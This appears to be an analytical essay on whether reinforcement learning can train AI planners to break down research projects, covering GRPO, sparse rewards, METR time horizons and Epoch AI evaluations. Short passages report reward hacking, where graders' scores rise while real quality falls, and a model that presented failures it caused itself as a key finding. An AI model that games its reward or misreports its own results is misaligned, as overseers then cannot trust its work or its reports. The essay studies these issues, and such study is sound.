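# Can Reinforcement Learning on Research Outcomes Teach AI to Break Down Research Projects?

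## What it means to split a research project, and how reinforcement learning trains a model

Research decomposition means splitting a research goal into subtasks that others can carry out. Each subtask needs a specification, a budget, a place in the order and a test of completion, and the split needs revising as results come in. In a human research group, a senior researcher usually does this work. In a system built from language models, a model called the planner, or orchestrator, splits the goal and delegates the subtasks. An executor, also called a sub-agent or worker, is the model or person that carries out a subtask.

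Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task and making the better attempts more likely. It has made language models much better at mathematics, where a program can check the answer. It is much less clear whether it can also teach a planner to split research projects, where the result comes late and costs a lot to obtain. If it can, a lab could automate whole research projects, and its staff would only choose the goals. Otherwise, AI research could be automated only at the level of subtasks, and the supply of people who split projects well would limit how many executors a lab could use.

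### One project, split well and badly

Suppose a lab wants its next language model to reach the same benchmark scores with 10% less training compute, and hopes to do this by improving the data mix. A language model learns from a huge body of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words), and the data mix is the share of that text that comes from each source, such as web pages, code, mathematics and encyclopedias. In *Olmix*, a study for the open Olmo 3 models, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) trained models with one billion parameters and found that their best mix matched the performance of the sources' natural proportions in a third as many training steps. A lab that has already tuned its mix has less to gain, so 10% is a reasonable target but not a certain one.

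A sound split starts with measurement. The lab picks its benchmarks, removes training documents that contain the test questions (this contamination raises scores without improving the model), and measures how much scores vary between runs that differ only in their random seed. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models on 25 bodies of text. At one billion parameters, some scores had a standard deviation of two percentage points between such runs.

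Next come small training runs at several model sizes, each size with a range of mixes, and then an extrapolation from those runs to the full size. Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, did this with language models of 412 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The simpler of their two formulas has the form

L = E + M(h) + a/Nᵅ + b/Dᵝ

where L is the model's prediction error (its loss), N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and h the list of shares. M is a term that depends only on the shares, and the small runs supply the constants. Once the constants are known, a computer can search for the shares that make L smallest. Ten to twenty different mixes were enough for a good fit.

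Before paying for the full run, the lab trains one mid-sized model on the predicted mix to check the prediction. Shukor and colleagues ran a similar check with seven-billion-parameter models, and those trained on their predicted mixes beat one trained on equal shares and one trained on the standard proportions.

In the poor split, the lab trains models of a single small size on a range of mixes, then goes straight to the full run with the best one. This can go wrong if the best mix changes with model size. Li, Gu and Zhang (2026), in *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization*, found that larger models do better with more general knowledge in the mix and less mathematics and code. Their 55-billion-parameter model averaged 0.514 on seven benchmarks when trained on a mix tuned on small models, and 0.532 when trained on a mix extrapolated from several sizes. That gap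 is about as big as the seed noise in *DataDecide*, so alone it would prove little. But the extrapolated mix also did better when the goal was mathematics, code or knowledge, with a lead of nearly five points in mathematics.

The best mix in a short run can also be wrong for a long one, because good sources tend to be small and a long run repeats them more. If a run has T tokens and a source of n tokens has share h, the model sees that source T × h / n times. With a 20% share, a source of one billion tokens is seen twice in a run of 10 billion tokens and 32 times in a run of 160 billion, by which point the model learns very little from further repeats. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured the resulting error with one scarce source and one plentiful one. For a model of 1.17 billion parameters, the best share found in a run one-sixteenth of the full length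 was off by 0.70 to 0.85, on a scale from 0 to 1. When they shrank the scarce source along with the run, so that the number of repeats matched, the error fell to between 0.10 and 0.15.

The shortcut can still work. Magnusson and colleagues found that ranking training sets at one small size picks the better of two for a one-billion-parameter model about 80% of the time, and that eight ways of extrapolating from several sizes did no better for the compute they used. The formula above implies that the best mix is the same at every scale, because h appears in a term of its own, while the other formula from the same paper lets the best mix change with scale. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, finds both assumptions among current methods. A lab that tests at only one size cannot find out which assumption holds for its own data until the full run is over.

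### The planner's decisions

The planner has to choose the subtasks, put them in order and write their specifications. Order matters because a contamination check that comes after the small runs may force the lab to repeat them all. Specifications matter because a small omission can reverse a result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, trained the same small model on two versions of a web corpus that differed in how strictly their makers had removed duplicates. The less strictly filtered version produced the better model at one learning rate (the size of each training step) and the worse model at a slightly higher one. So "find out which corpus is better, using a small model" is incomplete as a specification, because it leaves out the learning rate. To address this, they trained the small models at a very low learning rate, which brought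 the ranking of 23 data recipes close to the ranking from well-tuned larger models.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to how companies divide the work. A data team compares recipes under fixed training settings and gives the best one to a training team, which tunes the settings to suit it. This division separates two choices that depend on each other, although it looks natural on an organization chart.

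Budgeting for pilot runs is hard because they can use more computation than they save. If the full run takes 100 units of computation and the new mix saves 10, pilot runs that take more than 10 produce a net loss on that run. The small language-model runs in Shukor and colleagues' study took about four times as much computation as their seven-billion-parameter run, partly because the study was testing the method and trained far more mixes than the method needs. The same pilots would take very little computation compared with a run a thousand times larger, but researchers would have to extrapolate much further from the results.

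An executor uses a completion test to decide when to stop. For the extrapolation, the test might require the formula to predict the loss of larger, unseen models to within 1%. Shukor and colleagues' simpler formula would pass on one web corpus, where its error was 0.31%, and fail on Wikipedia text, where its error was 4.45%. The planner would then order more runs or accept the risk.

Finally, the planner must judge when to split the project again. Chen and colleagues report that developers repeatedly added, dropped and revised datasets while building the Olmo models, and each change makes the old mix out of date. Starting over each time takes many small runs. Over five such changes, they instead kept the old proportions among the untouched sources and recomputed only the rest, which preserved 95% of the benefit with 74% fewer small runs.

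This skill differs from choosing a research question, such as whether to look for savings in the data or in the model's architecture. It also differs from carrying out a subtask, such as launching the runs or fitting the formula. With the poor split above, the project can fail even though its goal is sensible, and even if every executor does flawless work.

### How reinforcement learning works

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability to each possible next action, given what it has seen so far. For a language model, an action is a token of text or a call to a tool. A rollout is one attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final result, and the reward is a number that scores it. In each round of training, the model produces rollouts, a grader scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in high-scoring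 rollouts more probable.

A common algorithm for this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training a model on mathematics problems. Earlier practice used a second model to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that model and compares several rollouts of the same task with each other. Each rollout gets an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

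In an invented example, the reward for the data-mix project is the percentage of compute saved. The rewards from four rollouts have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 5.

| Rollout | Compute saved (%) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Several sizes, extrapolation, confirmation | 12 | +1.4 |
| One small size; the mix happens to carry over | 6 | +0.2 |
| Several sizes, but an executor's bug spoils part of the data | 4 | −0.2 |
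| One small size; the mix does not carry over | −2 | −1.4 |

GRPO then makes the actions in the top two rollouts more likely and those in the bottom two less likely, in proportion to the advantage. To keep the model from changing too fast, GRPO caps how much any one update can gain from shifting an action's probability and penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself. In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, so in this example the model becomes slightly more likely to repeat a poor split that got lucky and slightly less likely to repeat a sound one that met a bug. Working out which decisions in a rollout caused its reward is the problem of credit assignment, which Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, call largely unsolved for long tasks.

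GRPO also needs rollouts that differ in score. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that a group whose rollouts mostly score the same contributes almost nothing to training, no matter how many of the rollouts were wrong. If the reward in the example were 1 for reaching the 10% target and 0 for missing it, and all four rollouts missed, the model would learn nothing from four complete projects.

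The compute saved is an outcome reward, a score for the final result alone. An intermediate reward is a score for a plan or a step, given before the final result is known or separately from it. A grader might award points when the small runs finish with a good fit, or check the plan against a rubric, a list of criteria. *DeepSeekMath* tried scoring each step of a solution, with a token's advantage equal to the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that end at or after it. A planner trained that way would get feedback on its measurement plan well before the full run, provided the step scores were meaningful.

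Higher scores from the grader may not mean better work for long. Training past the point where they do is called over-optimization. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how the score usually keeps climbing while actual quality levels off and then falls. In a milder case from *What Broke & Why* (2026), a search agent earned partial credit for answers that overlapped with the correct one. Its reward held at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

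An imperfect grader is not always harmful, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a grader that still ranks everything correctly because it is wrong by the same amount every time. GRPO removes such an error because it subtracts the group mean. Errors are dangerous when the planner can increase them through its own choices. For example, a grader that overrates long lists of checks will train the planner to write them. Outcome rewards have the same weakness, since a training data mix that includes benchmark questions would appear to save a great deal of compute.

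### Three things "it can be trained" may mean

People who say that reinforcement learning can teach a model to break down research projects may mean any of three claims, and evidence for one may give little support to the others.

The elicitation claim is that training brings out an ability the model already has. A model might write a sound split once in fifty attempts, and training could make it do so nearly every time. There is good evidence for this in mathematics. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, took a small model that solved 10% of a set of competition problems before reinforcement learning and 19% after it. They then let the untrained model write the solutions, substituting the trained model's choice only where the two models' preferred next tokens differed, about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the gain. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement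 Learning?* (2026) found that for 29 school-level problems a model got right only after training, the untrained model could solve every one within 64 tries.

Other work suggests a larger role for training. The same paper reported modest further gains in reasoning with much longer training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build solutions the original model lacked by combining steps it could already do, and *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) finds that this happens only when the model already has the component skills. All of these experiments used tasks with checkable answers, far shorter than a research project. Still, they suggest checking before training any planner whether it ever produces a sound split by itself, because if it never does, an outcome reward has nothing to reinforce.

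The similar-projects claim is that training improves plans for projects like those in the training set. For example, a planner that had practiced on hundreds of small data-mix projects would do better on a new one of about the same size. This is the easiest of the three claims to test, because researchers can hold some projects back and compare the planner's results on them before and after training. Success could mean that training brought out an ability the model already had or taught it a new one, but the difference doesn't matter to a lab that only wants cheaper data-mix studies.

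The frontier claim is that training yields the skill needed for months-long projects at the leading labs. Those projects are too long and expensive for a lab to run thousands of times for practice, and some of their subtasks will have no precedent in the training set. The skill would therefore have to carry over from short projects to long ones. Inferring that it will from results on short projects alone is much like the lab's reasoning when it fixed its data mix at a single small size. The inference may be right, but checking it requires testing planners on projects of several lengths and recording whether the benefit of training holds up as the projects get longer.

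## The case that planning is one more long-horizon skill

Reinforcement learning has taught language models to debug programs and work through long mathematical arguments without anyone writing down how to do either. Optimists expect models to learn to break down research projects in the same way. Developers would give a model long research tasks and score the results, and the model would learn to plan because good plans earn more reward. Researchers call such a task, together with its tools and grader, an environment.

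The argument has four premises:

1. The result of a long project depends on how someone split it.
2. Training strengthens whatever in a rollout tends to precede reward, and the split is in the rollout.
3. Developers can build enough research environments that produce a score.
4. Skill gained on projects of hours extends to projects of months.

Much of this argument has already been published. In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare today's reinforcement learning with language modeling before GPT-3, the 2020 model that could pick up a new task from a few examples. Before GPT-3, developers fine-tuned a model for each narrow task. Training on a huge and varied body of text made much of that unnecessary, and Barnett and his colleagues expect a similar jump once models are trained across thousands of varied environments. To get that many environments,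 they propose "replication training", in which a model has to build a copy of an existing program from a detailed specification, and the copy must behave identically. They expect this to teach models to recover from their mistakes and work steadily on jobs that would take a person a month.

They are cautious about planning, though. They write that even sophisticated AI coders "won't necessarily be competent at high-level management and agentic planning" outside narrow software domains, and they call replication training a bridge to some later method. They also have a commercial interest in what they do defend. They published the essay through their company, Mechanize, which the research firm SemiAnalysis lists among the builders of environments. The essay ends by advertising jobs for engineers to work on them. Their doubt about planning deserves some extra weight because it doesn't help their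 sales.

### How much depends on the split

One reason to think the split matters is that a poor one can ruin the data-mix project even with flawless executors. Another is that a good split can greatly reduce the number of steps needed. Suppose a project takes 690 steps, an executor gets each step right 99% of the time, and one slip ruins the result. The project succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, because 0.99⁶⁹⁰ is about 0.001. If slips can be detected only at the end, the lab should expect to run about 700,000 steps to get one success. Now suppose a planner cuts the project into ten pieces of 69 steps, each with a test that reliably tells success from failure. Each piece succeeds about half the time, so the ten pieces need about 20 attempts in total, or 1,380 steps.

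Nearly all of that saving comes from the tests. If each test lets through half of the failed pieces, a piece that passes is sound only two-thirds of the time, and all ten are sound less than 2% of the time. So a planner that divides a project sensibly but writes poor completion tests gains very little.

The same arithmetic also leads to an objection. As executors improve, the success of a project of a given length depends less on how it is split, so its result is weaker evidence of whether the split was good. At 99.9% reliability per step, the unsplit project succeeds half the time and takes about 1,380 steps on average, while the split one takes about 740. Splitting therefore reduces the average number of steps less than twofold, compared with about 500-fold at the earlier, lower reliability.

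Defenders of the argument can reply that labs with better executors will take on longer projects, where slips matter again, and that splitting a project has uses besides catching slips. More reliable executors wouldn't have helped the lab that tested at one size, since nobody there made a slip. But even that lab could have picked the better data by luck, because tests at one small size often do. The premise is true, then, but outcomes can depend so weakly on the plan that many poor plans do fine.

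### What the training strengthens

GRPO treats the text of a plan like any other text in the rollout. Suppose sound ways of splitting a project reach the target 60% of the time and poor ones 40%, and the model tries both equally often. With a reward of 1 for reaching the target and 0 for missing it, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Sound splits then get an average advantage of +0.2 and poor ones −0.2. Over enough rollouts, the model should learn to choose sound splits more often. Critics doubt that a lab can run enough rollouts when each one is a research project, or that it can keep bad execution and bad luck from obscuring the difference.

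For training to improve planning, the model also has to try different ways of splitting a project. Each advantage in a GRPO group is measured from the group's mean reward, so the advantages add up to zero. If every rollout of a task opens with the same plan, word for word, the updates to that plan cancel out. (The cancellation is inexact in versions that weight rollouts by their length.) Training then changes only what the rollouts do differently afterwards, which is the execution. A model that habitually splits projects one way could become much better at executing them without changing how it splits them.

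The model also has to do the splitting itself, and in many long training tasks someone else has done part of it. *R-Horizon* (2025) builds long problems by chaining short ones so that they depend on each other. Reinforcement learning on these chains improved how models distributed their thinking over a long problem, which is a kind of budgeting, but the researchers chose and ordered the pieces. Replication training leaves more to the model. The specification of a 10,000-line encryption tool fixes what the program must do but not which part to write first, so the model does some of the splitting during the rollout. It still gets no practice in deciding what the finished product should be or how to tell whether it works.

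Training can also strengthen a habit that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) compares agents that work by typing commands into a computer terminal and that learned from recorded runs of different maximum lengths, labeled 4K to 16K. Longer recordings made the agents more persistent but no better at judging when the work was done. The persistence helped on tasks where they had to recover from errors. But on tasks that the 8K agent already handled well, the 16K agent often produced a working program, noticed a small formatting flaw and broke the program while trying to fix it. On one text-editing task, the 8K agent succeeded in five of eight attempts and averaged 13 rounds of work per attempt, while the 16K agent succeeded in three of eight and averaged 23 rounds. Eight attempts are too few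 to put much weight on the success rates, but the longer runs fit the broader pattern, in which 89% of the 8K agent's successes came within 20 rounds, compared with 81% of the 16K agent's.

### Building enough environments

Barnett and colleagues estimate how much practice their proposal needs by scaling up from DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model trained on roughly 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes a problem, a person would need about six years of non-stop work to solve them all. The reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, roughly a thousandth of what frontier labs use for pretraining, the initial training on text. If developers matched that pretraining figure and reused each task as often as DeepSeek did, they would need enough tasks to occupy a person for about 6,000 years. Barnett and colleagues settle on 10,000 years as an order of magnitude, since future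 runs may reuse tasks more or less often. They think the expense is reasonable because computation already makes up most of the cost of training.

For software this is ambitious but imaginable, because so many finished programs exist to copy. Research projects are harder to supply. Ten thousand years of non-stop work is about 88 million hours, which is enough for a billion five-minute problems or 88,000 projects of 1,000 hours each (about six months of full-time work). Each project would need its own starting point, budget and grader. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, released a test suite in January with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it had measured how long people take on only five of them. Training environments don't need those measurements, so the comparison is loose, but it gives some idea of how much labor long tasks demand.

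Automation could reduce that labor. *KLong* (2026) describes an open-source agent trained with the help of Research-Factory, a pipeline that builds training data and scoring rubrics automatically. Environments can also resemble real projects more closely than a fixed specification does. SemiAnalysis describes combining a code editor with copies of workplace software such as Slack, so that the model can receive a request for a different feature halfway through a task. A model that trains on such tasks practices revising how it has divided up the work, although it does so in response to a customer's request rather than a surprising result.

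Grading is the harder problem. A replication task can be graded against the original program, and even there Barnett and colleagues say that thorough tests take substantial engineering effort. A research project has no original to compare against, so to grade the data-mix project, the environment has to train and measure a new language model on the proposed mix for every rollout. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

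A developer could avoid most of these costs by building research environments that take hours instead of months, and that may well be what happens. But the argument would then depend almost entirely on the hope that skill at short projects will carry over to long ones.

### The trend from hours towards months

The most striking evidence for that hope is the growth of the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the measurement. For most tasks, METR pays skilled people to attempt them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

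In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the longest horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and estimated that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that pace it would reach about 170 hours, a month of full-time work, in less than ten months, and 1,000 hours in about 19 months.

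The growth rate of time horizons seems solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's earlier data allowing for errors in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves are less certain, because a consistent error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be off if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that the reanalysis did not test.

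It is less clear how much improvement a doubling represents. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the models. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes with much less improvement than it needed to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the usual assumption held up fairly well, which mildly supports extrapolating from today's horizons. But there is less data on the longest tasks, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that task suite.

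Models' horizons may be far shorter on real work than on these tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons at an 80% success rate. Estimates of METR's measure, extrapolated from an index of model capabilities, were 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. If the ratio of 33 stayed constant, real work would trail by about a year and a half at the rate METR's horizons are growing, but Naam argues that the ratio is increasing. Naam also addresses the objection that part of the gap may come from tasks in the companies' data that nobody could have completed.

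METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides another kind of evidence, drawn from internal data at Anthropic, a leading AI company. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

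The finding shows that AI is already useful in frontier research, but not whether the models split the projects or carried out pieces that people had specified, since either could speed up a lab. There is also some reason to doubt that the acceleration extends to planning. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a speed-up in public measures of capability too, but the three measures that showed it were concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI cautions that harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much.

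### Steadier steps or better plans

A longer horizon need not mean better planning. Suppose a task needs N steps, each succeeds with probability q, and one failure ruins the task. The chance of finishing is qᴺ. Setting this equal to one half gives the length at which the model succeeds half the time:

N = ln 0.5 / ln q

At q = 0.99 the horizon N is 69 steps, and at q = 0.999 it is 693, a tenfold increase with no improvement in planning. When q is close to 1, N is roughly 0.69 / (1 − q), so halving the slip rate doubles the horizon. A model whose slip rate halved every 3.6 months would reproduce METR's whole trend without getting any better at splitting up work.

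A model with a better memory could also finish longer tasks with the plans it already makes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents for long tasks, treats planning and decomposition separately from both memory and execution. It also points out that researchers often confuse three things: how many steps a task needs, how much text a model can attend to at once, and whether a system retains information between sessions.

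Still, slips at a constant rate can't explain all of a model's failures. METR reports results for GPT-5, a 2025 OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If slips had occurred at a constant rate per minute of human work, its chance of success on each of these tasks would have been between 40% and 63%. It would have passed all six attempts on fewer than 7% of the tasks and failed all six on fewer than 5%. So tasks of similar length differ greatly in something other than the number of chances to slip. A model that fails a task every time may lack a piece of knowledge or a component skill, or it may approach the problem in the wrong way, perhaps by splitting it badly.

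Splitting projects better can also lengthen the horizon. In the 690-step example, the planner with reliable tests finished a project ten times longer than the executor's horizon, without any improvement in the individual steps. We therefore can't tell from the trend how much, if at all, planning has improved.

METR's tasks require some planning. Its typical task of several hours resembles debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a new problem and the next step depends on what has already failed. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because anyone could divide them among a thousand people. But METR's tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, so its staff have already written the overall specification and the completion test, both of which a planner in a research project has to write.

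### From short training tasks to longer ones

The trend comes from comparing different models on a range of tasks, and developers may have trained the newer models on longer tasks as well as improving them in other ways. A cleaner test of whether skill carries over to tasks of a different length is to train a model on tasks of one length and test it on tasks of another.

*State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports such a test with a small language model (1.7 billion parameters). Before training, the model completed 10% of four-step workflows and none of the longer ones. After training on four-step workflows, it completed all the four-step ones, 25% of the eight-step ones and none of the 16-step ones.

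The researchers also measured how often the model chose the right next action when given a correct record of all previous steps, which removes the effect of its own earlier mistakes. Past the fourth step, its accuracy was 68.8% in eight-step workflows and 50.4% in 16-step ones. These error rates account for the failures well. At 68.8% accuracy, the model would have a 22% chance of completing the remaining four steps, close to the 25% observed. At 50.4%, it would have about one chance in 3,700 of completing the remaining 12.

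The change in q matters for the argument about planning. The model's accuracy fell as soon as tasks exceeded the length it had trained on, even though its 100% reliability on four-step tasks would have predicted success at any length. The result changed when the researchers trained models directly on the longer workflows, so the longer tasks were learnable. But nobody can do the same with thousands of six-month research projects, which is a problem for the optimistic view.

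This result comes from one small model that learned from examples of correct actions, not by reinforcement learning. The longer workflows also involved more accumulated files, so clutter may have caused part of the drop. A larger model with more varied training might carry its skill to longer tasks, as Barnett and colleagues expect. *KLong* offers some support for this. It first trained an agent on recorded runs cut into sections, then applied reinforcement learning with time limits that grew in stages. The agent did substantially better than strong baselines on very long tasks and also improved on other kinds of coding work. But the improvement on other coding work shows transfer to different kinds of tasks, not longer ones, and the growing time limits suggest that the developers found it worthwhile to train directly on longer runs.

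### How models do at planning itself

A few evaluations come closer to the planner's own work. Newsroom America reports that METR's November update included tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. The same models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Designing an evaluation is close to writing a completion test, because both require deciding in advance what evidence would show success.

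*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, Epoch AI's test of whole research projects. Recent models try to discover a new machine learning technique, and the evaluation compares their result with a technique from a human-authored paper they have never seen. In the first version, the human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts reached 15% of its performance gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

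That is a poor result for end-to-end research, but it is weaker evidence about planning than it may seem. A model could fall short because it never had a good idea, split a good idea into the wrong experiments, or made errors in its code, and we can't tell which from a single score. Comparing the model's work with a successful published technique also sets a high standard, since most research projects don't produce one.

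Epoch AI's tests on its own office work are more informative about planning. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 realistic tasks in the October 2026 round. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the tasks included planning research projects as well as jobs like graphic design, and that the models' work had to meet the same standard as an employee's. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. If a model met all the criteria for a task, Epoch AI could hand that task over to it.

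The models proposed promising research directions but struggled to decompose them into experiments that someone could carry out. In one pilot experiment measuring other models' abilities, GPT-6 Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A good planner would have seen the missing answers as a sign to raise the budget and rerun the pilot, so GPT-6 Astra made a mistake in revising the plan as well as in setting the budget.

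By November the results had partly changed. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, but none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. These averages combine research tasks with other office work, so they don't show how much of Fable 5.2's lead came from planning. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and have trouble picking out the main findings. Relying on a first attempt is a particular weakness in a planner, which has to revise how it divides the project when results come in.

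Defenders of the four premises can fairly answer that weak planning today doesn't refute their prediction, because labs have not yet trained models on whole research projects at anything like the scale their prediction assumes. But if planning were one more long-horizon skill, it should also have improved with the long coding tasks that models already train on. The models that Epoch AI and METR tested write excellent code and can work for a long time, yet they still set budgets badly and design evaluations that nobody wants to use. Training on long software tasks is therefore unlikely to be enough, so their prediction depends on training in which the model makes the research plan itself and the reward depends on how the research turns out.

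## How little and how late a project's result tells the learner

A reward based on how research turns out carries very little information about how to plan, and it arrives late. These problems need different remedies, because running more projects at once yields more information but doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

### How many bits a result carries

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An answer that we could have guessed carries less. If a planner succeeds at a type of project with probability p, and the reward records only success or failure, then one rollout carries on average at most

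H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. At p = 0.5 this is exactly 1 bit. At p = 0.02 a success is a surprise and carries 5.6 bits, but it happens once in 50 attempts, and each failure carries only 0.03 bits. The average is 0.14 bits.

The length of the rollout doesn't appear in the formula, so the longer the project, the less the model learns per token it writes. The philosopher Toby Ord made this argument in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, each token supplies at most about 16 bits early on, roughly enough to pick one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000, and about 3 bits once the model predicts text well. Ord guessed that o3, a 2025 OpenAI model, wrote about a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour and a half. At that length, a pass-or-fail reward in reinforcement learning supplies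 a millionth of a bit per token at p = 0.5, and about a seventh of that at p = 0.02. By this count, pretraining supplies at least three million times as much information per token.

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, added that scored attempts compare worst with demonstrations when the model usually fails. Showing a model the right answer gives it −log₂ p bits of information, where p is its chance of finding the answer alone, so a demonstration gives more information as p falls. At p = 0.02, a demonstration gives 5.6 bits and a scored attempt 0.14, a fortyfold difference. The two are equal at p = 0.5. Patel also assumes, by analogy with scaling laws, that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computation. If so, a model that starts at one success in 100,000 attempts would learn almost nothing from each scored attempt for most of its training.

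Finer scores help somewhat. Ord suggests partial credit, but doubts a model could get more than a few useful bits from it. If a lab could reliably sort its data-mix projects into eight levels of success, each result would carry at most three bits, which is still very little for a month of work.

### Groups in which every rollout fails

When successes are rare, the model learns nothing from many GRPO groups because every rollout in them fails. If 2% of rollouts succeed, the chance that all eight in a group fail is 0.98⁸, or about 85%.

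| Success rate p | Bits per rollout, at most | Groups of eight with no gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 17% |
| 0.083 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 85% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 99% |

The row at 0.083 is a threshold that Aphale and Liu (2026) derive for groups of eight in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*. Below it, most groups provide no learning signal. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that GRPO's gradient is largest when half the rollouts succeed, which is also where H(p) peaks.

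When p is low, even the groups that contain a success give an unreliable update. At p = 0.02, about 93% of them contain exactly one success. The successful rollout gets an advantage of +2.6 and each of the other seven gets −0.4, so the update depends almost entirely on what one planner did, including anything irrelevant to its success.

*EP-GRPO* (2026) surveys several remedies. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, discards groups whose rewards are all equal and samples again. At p = 0.02, that takes about 54 rollouts for each usable group. This is a small amount of computation for school mathematics, but here each rollout is a research project. Other methods build an artificial advantage from the model's uncertainty about each token, which keeps training going but adds no information about whether the plan was good.

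*Train Less, Learn More* (2026) offers some evidence that empty groups matter in practice. Across checkpoints of two GRPO variants, performance tended to be worse when every rollout failed on a larger share of problems (r = −0.86). This correlation doesn't show that empty groups caused the worse performance, since a weaker model will also fail more often.

Nobody has published a value of p for planning research projects. On METR's checkable tasks, p is 0.5 at a model's time horizon, but research projects of the same length are probably harder to pass. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when their work is scored holistically rather than algorithmically. Still, as models improve and their time horizons grow, empty groups become rarer at any given project length, which favors the optimists on this point.

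### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning plainly works despite providing so few bits per token, so something else must matter too. Ord acknowledges this and guesses that it works because it teaches narrow skills in great depth. DeepMind's Go program was superhuman at Go but could not play tic-tac-toe. On this view, a planner trained on data-mix projects might become excellent at them without getting better at other kinds of projects. That would be enough for the similar-projects claim but would count against the frontier claim, which needs the skill to carry over to unprecedented subtasks.

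In July 2026 the AI researcher Beren Millidge gave a different explanation. Most of the bits in pretraining concern the wording of text, which has little to do with succeeding at a task, while the few bits in a reward concern exactly the objective the developers care about. A strong pretrained model already has most of the knowledge it needs, so a small change in the right direction can improve it a lot. Millidge points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten updates. He also notes that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than rewarding them, although imitation provides a signal on every token and should work much better if only the number of bits mattered.

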